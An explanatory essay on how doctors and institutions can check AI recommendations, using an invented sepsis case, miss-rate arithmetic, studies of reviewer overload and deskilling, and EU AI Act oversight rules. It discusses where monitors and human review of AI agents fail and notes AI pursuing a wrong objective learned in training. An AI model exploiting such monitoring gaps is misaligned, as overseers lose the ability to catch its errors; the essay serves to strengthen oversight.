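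Refusing the AI's advice is a sound default when the alternative is reasonably safe. The doctor can fall back on a dose within the usual range, whose risks she knows from long experience. A commander may have no safe alternative. Hill and Blair warn that a commander who rejects every plan he can't understand may lose to an opponent who accepts them, and the commander's own plan may be just as untested. The loss from following bad advice might then be no larger than the gain from following good advice, and under the formula he should follow any adviser that is right more than half the time. He would still need grounds to believe that this adviser is right that often, and rare crises leave almost no record to judge from.

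## How do the three checks combine, and what can pass all of them?

When an adviser's record is too short to judge it by, a decision-maker can at least use more than one check. Different checks suit different faults, so one may catch what another misses. For the doctor with a sepsis patient, they compare roughly like this:

| | Asking for reasons | Stress test in a digital twin | Value audit |
|---|---|---|---|
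| False fact (a loose sensor) | Often catches it, if someone checks the fact at the bedside | Misses it if the twin uses the same reading | Misses it |
| Bad inference (the timing flaw in the sepsis records) | Usually misses it, because the stated reasons sound normal | Catches it only if the twin doesn't share the flaw | Misses it |
| Harm in changed conditions (a stopped pump) | Misses it unless someone asks | Often catches it, if the twin includes those conditions | Misses it |
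| Wrong objective (survival at any cost) | Usually misses it, because the reasons take the goal for granted | May reveal some of its effects | Often catches a written objective, less often one that arose in training |
| Something important left out | May catch it if someone asks what counts against the advice | Misses anything outside the model | Catches it if the patient or family mentions it |
| Time | Minutes for each recommendation | Seconds to minutes for each run, after long work to build and validate the twin | Long work for each version of the system, plus a talk with each patient or family |
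| Expertise | Someone who can check the stated facts | Modellers, and clinicians who know what can go wrong | Auditors with access to the system and to patients' later outcomes |

### What gets past three checks

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are bad. Asking for reasons misses 40 of the bad ones, the stress test misses 50 and the value audit misses 60. If each check also wrongly rejects a tenth of the good recommendations, independently of the others, about 656 of the 900 good ones pass all three (900 × 0.9³).

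These rates are illustrative, but real reviewers can do about this badly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

If the misses are independent, 12 bad recommendations pass all three checks (100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). The share of bad advice among everything that passes is then

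12 / (12 + 657) ≈ 1.8%,

compared with 10% before the checks. But the misses may overlap. If the stress test and the value audit both miss all 40 cases that asking for reasons misses, the share is

40 / (40 + 657) ≈ 5.7%.

With that much overlap, the hospital would do better to use one check. Asking only for reasons would let through the same 40 bad recommendations and 810 good ones, so 4.7% of what passed would be bad. Adding the other two checks would catch no more bad advice and would reject another 153 good recommendations.

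The checks could also miss different cases, so that every bad recommendation fails at least one check and none gets through. The value of combining checks therefore depends on which cases each one misses, as well as how many. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to AI safety research, arguing that a technique that fails in different situations from the others can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when they do.

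### Why checks miss the same cases

Some bad recommendations are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose that half of the 100 bad recommendations are easy to spot and half are hard. Asking for reasons misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, the stress test misses 20% and 80%, and the value audit misses 30% and 90%. The overall miss rates are still 40%, 50% and 60%. Even if the checks are independent within each group, about 25 bad recommendations get past all three, nearly all of them hard. That is twice as many as before and raises the share of bad advice to 3.7%.

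*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general formula for an AI and one checker. Let b be the chance that the AI makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. The share of situations in which an error escapes is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the AI are also hard for the checker. People's errors can be correlated too. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

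Using AI for the checks adds further ways for them to fail together. If a hospital lets one language model write the explanation, build the twin and describe its own objective, a mistake in the model's medical knowledge could affect all three. Kim and colleagues found that separate models also share errors, especially if they have the same developer or base architecture. In Hossain and colleagues' main experiment, ten AI judges gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Using a different type of AI may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as graders and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

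All three checks may also draw on the same data. If the records leave something out, the AI can't cite it, the twin can't simulate it and the auditors can't measure it. Finally, the same people may review all three. A doctor who has read a persuasive explanation may look less critically at the simulation that follows.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how much combining reviewers helps. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. If the 11 systems he lists had missed errors independently, their scores imply that only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all, but seven in 100 did. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap in what they missed. Litvak had created all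 seven of these errors by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. He didn't count false alarms, so the pooled systems may also have raised many baseless objections.

### What independence would take

Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, a check is independent if the organisation doing it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that this separation no longer guarantees that two organisations will make different mistakes, because both may license the same AI model.

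A hospital would have to separate the sources of evidence too. The doctor should check the stated facts at the bedside or on the scan, not in the AI's summary. Another team should build the twin from other patients' data or from equations for blood flow. The auditors should have no stake in the sale and should measure outcomes missing from the AI's training records. Everyone involved should write down their view before reading anyone else's.

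The hospital can then test whether the separation worked. Suppose it plants 200 bad recommendations, and the explanation check misses 40% of them and the stress test misses 50%. If the misses were independent, about 40 would pass both. If 70 pass, the checks tend to miss the same errors, and multiplying their miss rates would give a combined rate of 20% when the real one is 35%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A result well above 1 means the checker is much worse at catching the AI's own errors, which are the ones the hospital most needs it to catch.

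### A bad dose that passes every check

In this invented case, a man with sepsis arrives in intensive care from a surgical ward, and the AI recommends little fluid and a high vasopressor dose. Past patients did well on that combination, mostly because they had come through the emergency department, where doctors had already given them plenty of fluid that the intensive-care records don't show. This man has had almost no fluid. The vasopressor will raise his blood pressure by tightening vessels that hold too little blood, while his kidneys don't get enough.

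The doctor asks the AI for its reasons, and it answers that the patient's average blood pressure is 58, that his lactate has doubled, and that similar patients did better with an early vasopressor. She confirms the blood pressure and the lactate, and the claim about similar patients matches the records. When she asks what counts against the dose, the AI mentions his age and a leaking heart valve. It doesn't mention earlier fluid, because its data contain no record of it.

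The hospital's digital twin learned from the same records. It simulates 10,000 nights on which pumps stop and hearts weaken, but it has no variable for fluid given before intensive care. The hospital has defined harm as an average blood pressure below 50 for more than five minutes. The vasopressor prevents this, so the dose fails on only a few nights.

The auditors have confirmed that the system aims for survival with independent living, and the family agrees that he would want this. Both are right about the objective, but the dose is bad because the system is wrong about how to achieve it.

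The doctor's own sense of a normal dose doesn't help either, because her colleagues often prescribe doses like this one. A phone call to the surgical ward would expose the error, because the ward has a fluid chart that none of the checks used. She could also give a small amount of fluid first and see how his blood pressure responds.

### Who should check what

The doctor had no time to rebuild the twin that night, and the hospital couldn't have known in advance that this patient would arrive short of fluid. Before the system goes live, the hospital should do the work that takes weeks or applies to every patient. It should validate the twin, audit the objective, check how the records pair treatments with measurements, and test how many deliberately planted bad doses its doctors stop. It should also tell doctors what the data leave out. A one-line warning that the system has no data on fluid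 given before intensive care would have helped this doctor more than a longer explanation.

Only someone at the bedside can find out whether tonight's readings are right, whether this patient differs from those in the training data, and what he or his family wants. A hospital that skips its share of the checking can't make up for it by requiring a doctor to review every dose.

### When there are only minutes

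A doctor with five minutes should choose a dose herself before she looks at the AI's. The experiments with heart sounds and sepsis doses leave it unclear how much this helps, but it takes little time and gives her a dose to compare with the AI's. If the two doses differ, she should check only facts that could change her decision, starting with the quickest to check.

One quick check can catch a good share of errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for errors in drafts based on companies' financial statements. It could look up one line at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When a draft contained an error, the reviewer caught it 32% of the time with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain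 an error (27 / 600). By the same arithmetic, a single lookup saves time at error rates above about 1.6% (3 / (0.32 × 600)). The detection rates are rough, as each comes from 25 drafts. In intensive care, a missed error can do far more harm than the loss of ten hours' work, which justifies a quick check even when errors are much rarer.

If the doctor is still unsure, she can choose a step that she can undo. Suppose that following the advice in full does 100 units of harm if it is wrong. Starting with part of the dose and measuring again after 15 minutes does only 10 units of harm if the advice is wrong, but the delay costs 2 units if it is right. If p is the probability that the advice is wrong, the cautious step is better when

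(100 − 10)p > 2(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 2.2%. If the advice has passed three checks whose misses are independent, p is 1.8%, and she should follow it in full at once. If the misses overlap as far as possible, p is 5.7%, and she should start cautiously. The numbers are invented, but they show that shared blind spots can change the right decision.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes reversibility among its criteria for how much an AI should do unsupervised, along with the consequences of an error, time pressure, ease of verification and exposure to attack. In sepsis, for example, a vasopressor's effect fades within minutes after a doctor turns it down, but fluid is hard to remove. Waiting can also be harmful, because untreated shock damages organs.

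She should refuse the recommended dose if a fact it depends on turns out to be false, or if the patient has ruled the treatment out. She should usually also refuse it if no similar patient has ever received such a dose and a more familiar one is available.

### Reviewing at high volume

At the rates in the first example, with independent misses, the three checks would stop 331 of the 1,000 recommendations, and 243 of those would be good. Reviewing all 331 at ten minutes each would take a senior doctor 55 hours, most of it spent on good advice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result of such workloads "oversight saturation". Reviewers start to trust the system too much, and repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. This can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

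AI companies already face an extreme version of this problem. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its AI systems' activity each week, and people read about 50 of them, after other AI has filtered and summarised the flags. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people review about 0.0001% of the agents' activity or less. They argue that with this much activity, reviewers must either rubber-stamp AI work or hand the review to more AI.

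A small amount of human review might be enough if the monitors rarely missed anything serious. But people who read only what the monitors select can't find out what the monitors miss. They would also have to read a random sample of the other transcripts. Even if they found no serious problems in 3,000 of these, the rate could still be up to about one in 1,000, by the rule of three.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Habit can also weaken checking. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious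 errors. He adds that accepting the AI's output can be rational for an employee facing time pressure and productivity targets.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists measures an institution can take. Besides having reviewers judge first, it can show them a range instead of a single figure, limit their workload, ask for their reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and audit a sample of these agreements. The audit is especially useful because it can show whether the other measures are working. A hospital should run one before trusting any of them, because most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

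### Losing the ability to judge

A doctor who compares the AI's dose with her own needs to stay good at choosing doses. The best evidence on whether AI erodes such skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible polyps as doctors examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

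A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
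| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it.

A moderate loss of skill would fit both results, so they conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was introduced were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, at 95% confidence. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were between 11% and 47% lower. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so changes in their patients could have affected the results. Neither tested whether doctors could still catch the AI's mistakes. Until better evidence exists, a hospital could have its doctors choose some doses without AI and track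 how well they do.

### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely by face or other biometric data, and that rule has exceptions.

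The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

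Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that these products still include medical devices, so the later date would apply to a sepsis adviser sold as a high-risk device. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

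The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendments did not postpone this right, which took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. Its practical reach is uncertain for now, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and the exemption for older systems may cover many of those in use. The right does not cover a patient whose doctor uses a system that is high-risk only as a medical device. The explanation also comes after the decision, so it helps people challenge the decision but not check the recommendation beforehand.

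The duties on oversight have weaknesses too. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act makes providers responsible for the duty about automation bias without adequately addressing how design and working conditions cause it, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. The amendments also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, not ensure that they understand it well enough, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that oversight rules assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much there is. A reviewer who can't may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame without real control.

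The Act does not require a stress test in a digital twin or a value audit. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures set in advance, but does not specify the method. The technical documentation must state what a system is designed to optimise. Auditors could start from that, but nobody has to check whether patients would endorse it. Article 27 comes closest, since it requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system.
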